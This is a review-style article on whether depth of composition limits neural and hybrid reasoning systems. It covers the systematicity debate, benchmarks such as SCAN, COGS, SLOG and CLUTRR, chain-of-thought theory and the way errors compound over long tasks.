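# Compositional generalisation in neural and hybrid reasoning systems: does depth of composition limit current models?

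## What composition depth is and how it is measured

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who knows what "twice" means and then learns a new verb can follow an instruction to do the new action twice without further teaching. The familiar parts, called primitives, are single words, facts, rules or operations that a person or machine already handles correctly individually. Researchers have argued since the 1980s over whether artificial neural networks can combine primitives in this way. A newer question, about depth, is whether such systems fail when they must apply many operations, each to the result of another.

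Linguists and philosophers start from the principle of compositionality, which holds that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine its meaning. A reader who understands "Caesar conquered Gaul" and knows who Cicero was can therefore understand "Cicero conquered Gaul". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), defenders of the principle point out that people understand a vast range of expressions they have never met before, and that people who understand some expressions can usually understand recombinations of their parts.

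### The argument of 1988

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn used such recombinations to argue that the mind cannot be a neural network at the level of thought. They opposed connectionism, which models the mind as a web of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. They defended the classical view that thinking operates on structured symbols, much as a computer program does.

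Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who knows how to say in English that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity, and explained it by arguing that speakers build both sentences from the same parts by the same rule. Someone who had only memorised lines from a phrase book could know one sentence without knowing the other. They argued that thoughts show the same pattern, and so must also have parts.

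The networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed have no such parts. One unit may stand for "P and Q and R" and another for "P and Q", so a network can be wired to infer P from the longer statement but not from the shorter one. An engineer could wire in both inferences, but Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this stipulates systematicity without explaining it. They argued that connectionists still needed a mechanism that yields only systematic minds, and that the only known one was classical.

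*From Frege to chatGPT*, a review of the debate, presents this as a dilemma in which networks either cannot reproduce the behaviour or do so by implementing a symbol system, which explains nothing new about the mind. Connectionists attacked the premises. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed to numerous attempts to build structured representations inside networks, so structure could not be what divided the two camps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism collects other replies. David Chalmers noted that the argument would rule out even a network that implements a classical program, and the brain is a network. Kenneth Aizawa and others noted that one can write a symbolic program that recognises "John loves Mary" but fails on "Mary loves John".

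These replies count against the claim that networks cannot be systematic, but not against the weaker claim that ordinary training may not make them so. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) takes the weaker position that networks can behave compositionally but that doing so is not straightforward for them, so we should expect some difficulty. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) holds that the 1988 challenge is still unmet. Test scores only partly settle the question. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues stress in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) that Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote about structure inside the mind, whereas benchmarks mostly score behaviour. A system can get right answers through a shortcut without having the structure, or it can have the structure and still fail because of a fault elsewhere.

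### Systematicity and productivity

*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) presents an artificial language that makes it easy to distinguish systematicity from the related property of productivity. Its commands are operations on strings of letters: *reverse* puts the letters in reverse order, *repeat* writes the string twice, and *echo* adds another copy of the last letter to the end. Operations can be nested, and the innermost is applied first.

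Suppose a network is trained on commands with at most two operations, including "repeat reverse A B" and "echo repeat A B", but never on a command that contains both *echo* and *reverse*. "Echo reverse A B", whose correct answer is B A A, then tests systematicity, because the pairing is new but the number of operations is familiar. "Echo repeat reverse A B" tests productivity, because it has three operations, more than any training command, although each neighbouring pair occurred in training. Reversing gives B A, repeating gives B A B A, and echoing gives the correct answer, B A B A A.

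The philosopher Robert Hadley proposed grades of systematicity, which Vegner and colleagues revive. A system is weakly systematic if it can handle new sentences in which every word appears in a grammatical position it occupied in training. It is strongly systematic if it can handle words in positions they never occupied in training, including in embedded clauses. Vegner and colleagues conjecture that weak systematicity brings no productivity, because a sentence of unseen length must put at least one word in a new position.

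Experimenters can measure the two abilities separately. SCAN, a benchmark of invented navigation commands, does this with different splits of its data. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Models that had mastered puzzles of three and four numbers solved around 40% of six-number puzzles when allowed 32 attempts. In a separate test, the training data left out a whole family of expressions, A/B+C and its extensions, and the models generalised to that family as well.

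Fodor and Pylyshyn made their own argument from productivity. People understand long sentences better when they have more time or pencil and paper, which suggests that they are limited by memory rather than knowledge. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can be given more tape without changing its program. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network can gain memory only by adding units, which makes it a different machine. Current language models can partly get around this objection by writing text and reading it back.

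### Depth, length, breadth and volume of computation

Composition depth is the number of operations a solver must carry out in sequence because each needs the result of the one before. In the string language, "reverse A B C D E F G H" is a long command of depth one. The command "append reverse A B , repeat C D", where *append* joins two strings end to end, contains three operations but has depth two, because the reversing and the repeating don't use each other's results.

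Longer problems are usually deeper as well, so a drop in accuracy on longer problems does not by itself show whether length or depth caused it. *Certify What You Plant* (2026), a study of training data for logical reasoning, therefore compares ranges of proof depth with matched numbers of premises. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) defines logical depth by applying every rule that fits the given facts, which produces a first layer of new conclusions, and then repeating the process to produce further layers. A provable statement has the depth of the layer in which it appears, and an unprovable one has the depth at which new conclusions run out. The unprovable cases need to be balanced by depth, or a model could use depth as a clue to the answer. The study trains models on problems up to depth 6 and 30 predicates and tests them up to depth 12 and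 60 predicates, relaxing each bound selectively.

Breadth is the number of different problems of a given size. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, measure depth and breadth on over 23 million statements of propositional logic with formal proofs. Statements built with "implies" alone form a broad and fairly shallow family. Variants of the pigeonhole principle (with more pigeons than holes, some hole holds at least two) form a narrow family, but their proofs can be exponentially long. To measure depth, Tong and colleagues count every distinct state that a proof passes through, including dead ends, because nobody knows the shortest route at the start. Counting only the states along the shortest proof could give the same statement a smaller depth, so depths reported in different papers may not be comparable.

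The total amount of computation is also different from depth. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares many easy Sudoku grids with a single hard one. The total work may be equal, but a solver can fill many blanks at once in the easy grids, so more processors shorten the job. In the hard grid, the blanks depend on one another, so extra processors don't help. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial when no network of feasible width can solve it in a number of layers that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems an ordinary computer can solve efficiently are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

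Many chains of operations that look serial can be done in fewer dependent steps. Adding a thousand numbers one at a time takes 999 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds. Depth therefore depends on the method as well as the problem, and a network may have found a shallower method than the one the test's designers had in mind.

### Transformers, written steps, programs and hybrids

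Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from other positions through a mechanism called attention, then transforms it. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one new token. Each layer works on all positions at once, so the number of layers caps the number of dependent steps in a forward pass, however hard the question is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, finds that essentially all known results place transformers without intermediate text in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve.

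Written steps, also called chain of thought, raise the limit on serial computation. The model writes an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that with T such steps, the possible number of serial computations rises to T. The gain depends on how T grows with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a logarithmic number of steps adds only a little. A number proportional to the input length lets a transformer recognise all regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can detect. A polynomial number lets it solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual formal definition of solving them efficiently.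 *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that even a small increase in the number of steps strictly enlarges the class of solvable problems. A model can also add serial steps without writing text, by running the same layers repeatedly before it answers.

These theorems all concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, and training may or may not find that setting. Developers of reasoning models try to find such a setting by training a language model, usually with reinforcement learning, to write long intermediate reasoning before it answers.

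A symbolic program applies explicit rules to symbols. Its rule for *reverse* works exactly on any string, including one that another rule has just produced, so greater depth takes more time and memory but doesn't reduce accuracy. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) notes that hand-written grammars are brittle on raw and noisy data, which neural networks handle well. A hybrid system combines a neural network with a symbolic program. In some hybrids, the network reads a picture or a paragraph and passes symbols to a logic engine. In others, it proposes proof steps to a checker or writes code that an interpreter runs, which is a case of tool use. The program then handles much of the deep composition, but the conclusion can still be wrong if the network misreads the input, even when the deduction is flawless.

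### The baseline for compounding errors

Even a system with enough layers and the right method makes mistakes. Suppose a task takes N steps, the system gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting every step right is p^N. Setting p^N = s and taking logarithms gives N = ln(s)/ln(p), the number of steps at which this chance has fallen to s. The horizon length is the number of steps at which the chance is one half, ln(0.5)/ln(p).

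| Step accuracy p | Steps until success falls to 50% | Steps until success falls to 90% | Chance of a clean run of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 | 99% |

When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the horizon (the task length a system completes half the time) is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting errors tenfold makes the horizon ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a gain too small to notice on a single-step test can greatly improve performance on long tasks. But a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 500-step task in less than 1% of attempts, even if it knows how to perform every step.

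The formula holds only if step accuracy stays constant, errors are independent, and no mistake is corrected later. Any of these conditions can fail. Accuracy may drop during a run because the text grows long or because a model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make others, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The true horizon is then shorter than the early steps suggest. Self-correction lengthens the horizon, as does repairing an error before the next step begins. For example, taking a majority vote among three independent attempts at each step raises step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.9997 and the horizon from 69 steps to about 2,300. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling of this kind to keep the arithmetic reliable in a 196-step computation.

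Dependence between errors is easier to overlook. Suppose step accuracy is 1 on half the problems in a test and 0.98 on the other half. The average is 0.99, for which the formula predicts 37% success at 100 steps. The actual success rate is 57%, because the system solves all of the easy problems and 13% of the hard ones. When errors cluster in certain problems, a calculation from the average underestimates the system's success rate on long tasks.

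### Different ways for depth to be a limit

"Depth limits the model" can mean several things, and a change that fixes one problem may not help with another. In the strictest sense, it means the network cannot represent the computation, so no setting of the weights in its fixed number of layers gives right answers at that depth of composition. The best evidence for this is a theorem. The experimental sign is that the model keeps failing even when the training data contain plenty of examples at that depth, but fails less when it has more layers or room for written steps.

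A network may also be able to represent the computation but have learned something else from its data, such as a shortcut that works only on shallow cases. The same architecture then succeeds once the training data includes the missing depth. *Composition Collapse* (2026) found roughly this. Training on problems of depth 2 and 4 raised performance by 20 percentage points at depth 6 but only 7 points at depth 8. Adding depth 6 to the training mix did not improve performance at depth 8 any further, while adding depth 8 largely closed the gap. Training coverage was therefore the limit up to depth 8, though the architecture could still impose a limit at greater depths.

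Per-step errors occur even at depths the model has trained on, and the first error can appear at different points in the task. They make accuracy decline gradually, roughly as p^N for N steps with per-step accuracy p, instead of dropping at a particular depth. Sinha and colleagues isolated these errors by giving models the plan and the necessary facts, leaving only execution, and accuracy still fell as tasks grew longer. Checking, voting, or splitting the task into smaller pieces should help. *LEAD* (2026) reports that isolating individual steps stabilises long procedures more than shortening the model's context does.

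A model may also fail because it has a sound procedure but stops too soon. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models learn both quick heuristics and slower, more general algorithms, and default to the heuristics when they have too little computation. Experimenters can test for this by allowing more computation while keeping the weights and questions fixed. If accuracy recovers, the model lacked only steps. In a hybrid system, the network may also have misread the input before any composing began, which experimenters can check by supplying the correct symbols by hand.

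Several of these explanations can fit the same curve of accuracy against depth, and a change that removes one limit can introduce another. Writing out intermediate steps gets around the fixed number of layers but creates a long chain in which errors accumulate. Tong and colleagues trained models on short proofs and tested them on longer ones. Models that wrote out proofs tended to beat models that answered immediately on the broad, shallow families, but fell behind them by as much as 50 percentage points on the deep pigeonhole family. Writing out the proof generally made models less likely to misjudge true and false, but many runs failed in a new way, by never reaching an answer.

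## Invented languages: SCAN and COGS

Testing whether a network can handle new combinations requires knowing exactly which combinations were in its training data. Invented languages make this easy, because a short grammar generates every sentence with its correct translation, and the experimenter chooses which ones to leave out of training. Two of the most widely used are SCAN, which consists of movement commands, and COGS, which consists of simple English sentences.

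### SCAN: new combinations and longer outputs

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. "Opposite" puts two turns before the action, and "around" produces four turns with the action after each. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the phrase they modify. "And" joins two sequences in the order given, while "after" reverses the order.

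In the SCAN command "jump opposite left after walk around left", "walk around left" means LTURN WALK four times, and "jump opposite left" means LTURN LTURN JUMP. "After" puts the walking first, so the correct output is LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP. SCAN has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 possible commands.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, updating an internal state. When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. Lake and Baroni then split the commands between training and testing in two more demanding ways.

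The first experiment tested whether a network could use a known command in new combinations. The training data contained "jump" only as a command by itself, alongside every kind of command built from "walk", "run" and "look". The best network got 1.2% of the composed "jump" commands, such as "jump twice", right. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, apparently because the action LTURN also occurs in the translations of many other commands, such as "walk left", so the training data included it in longer sequences. A learner that had extracted the rule for "twice" would not have needed any composed "jump" commands in training, but the network improved gradually as they were added, reaching 38.3% with eight and 88.4% with 32.

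The other division tested longer outputs. The networks trained on all commands that need up to 22 actions and were tested on commands that need 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8%, and nearly all the correct answers were at the shortest of the new lengths. Lake and Baroni suspected that the networks were stopping too soon, so they forced the output to the correct length. That raised the best network's score to 60.2%, but its accuracy still fell from about 96% at 24 actions to 23% at 48.

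This length split, often cited as a test of productivity, tests networks on longer outputs than they saw in training without making the commands any deeper. The longest outputs come from commands such as "jump around left thrice and run around right thrice", in which the longest chain of dependent operations has three steps: "around", then "thrice", then "and". "Jump opposite left thrice and run opposite right thrice" has the same structure but needs only 18 actions, so it belongs to the training set. "Jump around left thrice" is shallower than either, but it is in the test set because it needs 24 actions.

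### COGS: familiar words in new roles, and deeper nesting

SCAN covers very little of English grammar, and its commands cannot nest indefinitely. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a test that does include nesting. The network receives a sentence and must write its logical form, a list of statements about who did what. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes:

*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)

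Each x stands for the thing or event named by the word at its numbered position, counting from zero. x1 is the hedgehog, x2 is the eating and x4 is the cake. The hedgehog is the agent of the eating, and the cake is its theme (the thing acted on). The asterisk marks "the" rather than "a".

The COGS training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps, and the test has 1,000 examples for each of 21 kinds of gap. In most of these, a familiar word appears in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training but as an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Two kinds test depth. The training sentences nest clauses or prepositional phrases at most two deep, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", while the test sentences nest them 3 to 12 deep. Another kind introduces a new structure without extra depth. In training, phrases such as "on the plate"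 describe only objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), while in the test they describe subjects ("The cake on the table burned").

Kim and Linzen trained a small transformer and two recurrent networks. All three scored at least 96% on new sentences of familiar kinds, but the transformer averaged 35% over the 21 gaps. Kim and Linzen repeated the experiment with 100 training examples of each key word instead of one.

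| Gap tested (transformer) | One example per key word | 100 examples per key word |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun used as subject | 87% | 86% |
| Subject noun used as object | 31% | 86% |
| Noun seen only by itself, used as object | 6% | 82% |
| Active verb used in the passive | 99% | 99% |
| Phrase describing a subject | 0% | 0% |
| Clauses nested 3–12 deep | 0% | 0% |
| Prepositional phrases nested 3–12 deep | 0% | 0% |

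More examples of a word help a model with new uses of that word, but not with new structures. Kim and Linzen also tried a transformer with about five times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its average score was no better.

The zero scores on deep nesting may not reflect a limit on depth. "The cake on the table burned" also scores zero, though it contains only one prepositional phrase and has a short answer. Length is another confound. Among ordinary test sentences with familiar nesting, the transformer got only 13% right when the answer ran past 95 tokens. The recurrent networks got 68% right on those long answers but at most 2% on deeper prepositional phrases, so nesting caused them difficulty beyond the effect of length. About 90% of the errors on deep sentences were answers that ended too early.

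These sentences also do not require a long chain of dependent steps. In "the ball in the bottle on the table", the logical form links the ball to the bottle and the bottle to the table, and a solver can work out each link from neighbouring words. Kim and Linzen note that a machine with a fixed amount of memory could handle the nested structures they chose. The transformer is therefore unlikely to have failed because it had too few layers. A better explanation is that nothing in its training led it to treat the third clause the same way as the second.

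Researchers also disagree about whether the notation causes the low scores. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that incidental details of how COGS writes its logical forms strongly affect scores, so a low score may not show that a model has failed to grasp the meaning. In a later version of the task with the same meanings but different notation, small transformers' scores on new structures rose above zero but stayed low. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) replaced the logical forms with plain grammatical trees, and BART, a transformer already trained on large amounts of text, still scored only 4% on deeper clauses and 8% on deeper prepositional phrases. The notation accounts for some of the failure, but changing it has not produced a transformer that handles deep nesting well.

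### A visual test with one-word answers

Deeper sentences in COGS need longer answers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of depth from the effect of answer length. *On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning* (Ito, Dan and colleagues, 2024) uses a test called gCOG, in which the answer is always a single label. The network receives a 10-by-10 grid of coloured letters and an instruction. A simple instruction is to say whether an orange "t" exists. A deeper one contains a condition: if a pink "t" exists, give the location of the blue "z"; otherwise, give the shape of the green object. The network receives the grid as a list of category codes, so it does not have to recognise objects in an image.

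Ito and colleagues represent each instruction as a tree, in which a simple question has depth 1 and a question with one condition has depth 3. They trained six kinds of network. When the test paired familiar operations with familiar objects in new ways, the two best designs scored above 97%, compared with about 33% for guessing. On new combinations at depth 3, the best design scored 65.7%. All the networks trained on depths 1 and 3 performed at or below chance on depths 5 and 7. Increasing the number of layers from one to four improved the results on new combinations but did not change the results on deeper trees.

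Stopping early cannot explain these failures, because the network has only one label to produce. But deeper instructions are also longer, so the network may have failed at reading a long instruction rather than at carrying it out. Training on only depths 1 and 3 also does little to favour a rule that works at every depth over a separate procedure for each of the two.

### Practice at composing

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem six years later in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), training an ordinary transformer on 100,000 small languages instead of one. Each training episode gives the network a few examples from a newly generated grammar and new instructions to translate. A word that means "red" in one episode may mean "repeat three times" in the next, so memorising meanings does not help. To do well, the network has to work out the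 meanings from the examples and combine them. Training a network to learn new tasks in this way is called meta-learning.

Lake and Baroni created training episodes by shuffling word meanings within SCAN and within COGS. The error rate on composed "jump" commands in SCAN fell from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22% with these episodes. On the 18 types of COGS test that use familiar words in new ways, it fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the error rate was 100% on SCAN's length split and COGS's three structural tests.

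Meta-learning may fail on longer outputs and deeper nesting because shuffling word meanings gives the network practice with new vocabulary but never produces longer or more deeply nested examples. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning succeeds when it makes a new episode resemble the training episodes, and that it does not enable a standard network to generalise beyond them.

One of their results looks like an exception. In a separate task with made-up words, the network got 77.8% of queries right when both the instruction and the answer were longer than any in the study examples, slightly above the 72.5% that human participants achieved on longer answers. But the training episodes for that task had included answers of up to eight symbols, so the queries were not necessarily longer than those the network had practised on. Lake and Baroni take the result as a sign that the right practice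 could teach productivity, which they leave to future work. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) argues instead that such networks recombine familiar pieces without really composing them.

### More layers, more parameters, more data

If deeper composition requires a deeper network, adding layers should help. This is hard to test because extra layers also add parameters, and larger models tend to do better anyway. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, Steenkiste and colleagues (2024) therefore kept the number of parameters constant by making the layers narrower as they added more. They did this at three sizes (41, 134 and 374 million parameters), trained every model on ordinary text and then fine-tuned it on tests of compositional generalisation.

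Models with more layers generalised better, and not only because they were better at predicting text. The gains shrank quickly, though, and Petty and colleagues recommend building transformers with fewer layers than usual, since each layer adds to the running time. According to *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025), Petty and colleagues tested models with up to 32 layers, but accuracy stayed near zero on the cases that matter most here, COGS's deeper nesting and its modified subjects. Since 32 layers are more than enough for twelve nested clauses, this strengthens the case that the smaller networks did not fail for lack of layers.

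A more optimistic result comes from Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They defined a family of tasks built from M modules, each of which is a grid of numbers Θ. A task selects up to K of the modules, gives each a weight z, and adds them together. The correct output for an input x is

Ω · ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + … + z_KΘ_Kx),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and Ω is a final grid shared by all tasks. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with K. Redhardt and colleagues trained plain feedforward networks on some of the combinations and tested them on the rest. With enough training tasks and a large enough network, predictions on the unseen combinations became almost perfect, and the number of training tasks needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible ones. They also proved that a network can approximate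 the whole family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to M, so it does not have to memorise each task separately.

The result depends on which modules appear in training and which appear together. If a module never appears, or if some modules appear only with each other, the network may fail on combinations that involve them.

This set-up does not test greater depth. The modules are added together, so none works on another's output, and a task with six modules needs no more sequential steps than a task with two. The finding is good evidence that ordinary networks can be systematic, but it is not evidence about whether scale would help with a third nested clause or a fifth level of conditions.

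### Parsers with a grammar built in

Programs that apply hand-written grammar rules have always handled nesting well. Hybrid systems are more interesting because they learn part of the task from the same examples as the networks. Weißenhorn and colleagues adapted one of these, the AM parser, to COGS.

The parser's neural part assigns each word a small piece of a diagram with labelled gaps, and predicts which words combine with which. A fixed algebra then assembles the pieces using two operations. Apply fills a gap in one piece with another piece. In "the boy wants to sleep", for example, it puts "boy" in the gap for the one who wants. Modify attaches an optional description, such as "on the table". Both operations work the same way however many times the parser has already used them, so the network only has to get the individual connections right.

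With 100 examples per key word, the AM parser scored 100% on deeper clauses and 99% on deeper prepositional phrases. BART scored 0% and 10% with the same training data. LeAR, another parser built on an algebra, matched the AM parser with one example per key word. Giving BART the correct grammatical tree of each sentence did not help it with deep nesting.

The 99% result depended on one more piece of built-in help. In English, "on the floor" at the end of a sentence could describe any of several earlier nouns, but in COGS it always describes the nearest one. The parser had trouble learning this convention, and its accuracy on nested prepositional phrases was 41% until Weißenhorn and colleagues gave it the distance between each pair of words as an extra input. The algebra removed the limit on depth, but the parser still had to parse the sentence correctly, and it made more errors as phrases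 were nested more deeply.

Only three of the 21 tests in COGS involve new structure, as *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) points out. A successor, SLOG, has 17 such tests, six of which concern depth. These include centre embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another, as in "the mouse that the cat chased escaped". *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) compares a new hybrid with the AM parser and two pretrained transformers, T5 and LLaMA.

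| SLOG test | T5 | LLaMA | AM parser | Wei's hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, depth 3 | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases, depth 5–12 | 17% | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| Nested clauses, depth 3 | 61% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Nested clauses, depth 5–12 | 5% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Centre embedding, depth 3 | 64% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Centre embedding, depth 5–12 | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 100% |

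Wei's system places words in a row of cells, and each cell repeatedly updates its state from its own contents and those of its two neighbours. Every cell uses the same learned rule, and the system has no fixed algebra for combining words. Training gradually raises the number of update rounds from 1 to 60, so a deep sentence can have many rounds of local combination without a new rule for each level.

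The system still has a good deal of grammar built in. Wei chose a set of 24 grammatical types, used a standard parsing algorithm to find the correct types for every training sentence, and trained the network to reproduce them. Explicit rules then convert the types into a logical form. The title's "without hand-written rules" applies only to how the cells are updated.

Wei's hybrid scored 0% on sentences where a prepositional phrase describes the subject, because such phrases always came after the verb in the training data. It can interpret twelve levels of nesting but still fail on "The cake on the table burned". When Wei sorted the sentences in two mixed-score categories by their exact grammatical pattern, the system got either every sentence in a pattern right or every one wrong. Its overall score was 67.3%, slightly below the AM parser's 70.8%, and T5 and LLaMA both scored about 40%. The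 hybrid is limited by which local combinations occurred in training, and depth does not seem to matter within the tested range.

Other specialised methods also come close to solving SCAN and COGS. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, a 2025 paper that surveys them, argues that they need either extra training data or drastic architectural changes, which nobody has shown to work at scale beyond these benchmarks. This criticism applies less to the AM parser, which also performs well on ordinary English text.

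### Language models on the old tests

Large language models could also be shown a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. In 2022 Zhou and colleagues proposed least-to-most prompting, in which the model splits a problem into parts and solves them in order, with the earlier answers available. For "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", it would translate "jump around left", use that to translate "jump around left twice", do the same for the other half, and join the two. The prompts also allowed a shorthand for repetition, so the model could write "four times" instead of copying out the actions. With this method, an OpenAI model of the time reached at least 99% on SCAN, including on the length split, compared with 16% when it wrote out steps without splitting the command first. The prompt's writers supplied the method of decomposition, much as the AM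 parser's designers supplied its algebra.

Training a model directly on SCAN remains harder. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares training on correct outputs with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own output is correct. Reinforcement learning did better on the length split, most clearly at 24 to 26 actions. Accuracy generally declined with both methods as outputs grew longer.

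In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 language models a handful of examples from each of nine benchmarks. Larger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), did better overall than smaller ones. Asking models to write out their reasoning first made them worse on average, on the text benchmarks as well as the others. Zheng and colleagues traced part of the problem to inferring the rules, which comes before any composing. On a miniature version of SCAN, models were better at applying a given rule than at working it out from examples. Inferring the rules is particularly demanding on COGS, because models have to learn the whole notation from ten examples. Zheng and colleagues score each benchmark as a whole, so their results don't show how accuracy changes with nesting. They also warn that SCAN may have been in the models' training data.

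A model trained on much of the internet may already have seen any combination a tester chooses, so Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, stop testing on unseen combinations. They show the model every example and ask it for a program that reproduces them, then score the program from 0 to 100 by how compactly and correctly it captures the separate parts. In their task, four letters determine the contents of a four-by-four grid, and each letter controls four squares. When each letter controlled one row, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 96 and GPT-4o scored 0. When each letter controlled four squares chosen at random, o3-mini scored 1 and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5, scored 10. The letters act independently, so the difficulty came from discovering the parts, not from depth of composition.

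Nobody seems to have published scores for the leading models of late 2026 on SCAN's longest outputs or on the deepest sentences in COGS and SLOG. The results for GPT-4o and other models from its time are a poor guide to what current models can do.

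## Family-relation chains: CLUTRR and its successors

On COGS, the AM parser combined phrases correctly at every depth but still misread some sentences. Family stories let researchers test composition separately from reading, because the same problem can be given as prose or as a diagram of who is related to whom. The answer is always a single relation, however long the chain, so a network cannot fail by ending its answer too early. *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of such stories, and researchers have since used it to test neural networks, rule learners, language models and hybrids.

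### A chain of three relations

In one CLUTRR story, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and then phones his brother Boyd, who goes to a baseball game with his son Jim. The question is how Brett is related to Jim, and the story gives three relations to work from. Brett is Frank's father and Frank is Boyd's brother, so Brett is also Boyd's father. Boyd is Jim's father, so Brett is Jim's grandfather.

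Three relations, or hops, therefore take two compositions, and ten take nine. The order of composition can matter. A solver that starts from the other end concludes that Frank is Jim's uncle. This loses information, because an uncle may be an aunt's husband, whose father need not be Jim's grandfather.

To make a story, Sinha and colleagues generate a random family tree and choose a relation to ask about. They then repeatedly replace a relation with two others that imply it until they have the number of facts they want. Crowd workers wrote 6,016 short passages covering one to three facts each, and a program joins these into longer stories. Names are random, so they give no clue to the answer.

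Networks train on chains of two and three relations, or of two to four, and are tested on chains of up to ten. Every composition rule occurs in training, so the longer chains test productivity. But longer chains also come with more text to read, and the test uses wordings that never appeared in training. Lower accuracy on long chains could therefore come from errors in reading the text or in composing the relations. Crowd workers with limited time also did worse on longer chains, scoring above 70% on chains of up to three relations and 40–50% on longer ones, while trained annotators with unlimited time got everything right on chains of up to six.

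### Reading text or receiving the graph

Sinha and colleagues compared a graph attention network, which receives the people as points and the stated relations as labelled links between them, with several networks that read the story as text. On stories of two and three relations, the graph network scored 100% and the best text network 67%. Every network's accuracy fell steadily as the chains grew longer. All of them did better on long chains when the training data included chains of four relations, and the graph network improved the most, so its trouble with long chains was at least partly due to the limited range of chain lengths in its training data.

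The text networks did worse than the graph network mostly because they failed to interpret unfamiliar sentences. When Sinha and colleagues used the same wordings in training and testing, the text networks became competitive with the graph network, even though the test still contained new combinations of relations.

Extra information also lowered the graph network's accuracy. After training on clean stories, it scored 24% on stories with additional facts that created a second route between two people in the chain. Training on such stories raised its score to 98%.

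### Learning the rules

Some hybrids learn explicit rules from the graphs and then apply them to chains of any length. In *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020) introduced one called a conditional theorem prover, which works backwards from the question. To show that Brett is Jim's grandfather, it can choose the rule about a father's father and look for someone who is both Brett's child and Jim's father. It then treats each of those two relations as a new question. The prover learns which rules are worth trying, whereas earlier neural provers had to consider every possible proof and were too slow for large problems.

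*When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the first methods to reach near-perfect accuracy on CLUTRR. Two faster rule learners, R5 and NCRL, followed. Edge transformers, which store information about each pair of people instead of each person, did somewhat worse but still well. Long chains are therefore not a serious obstacle for a suitably designed system that receives the graph.

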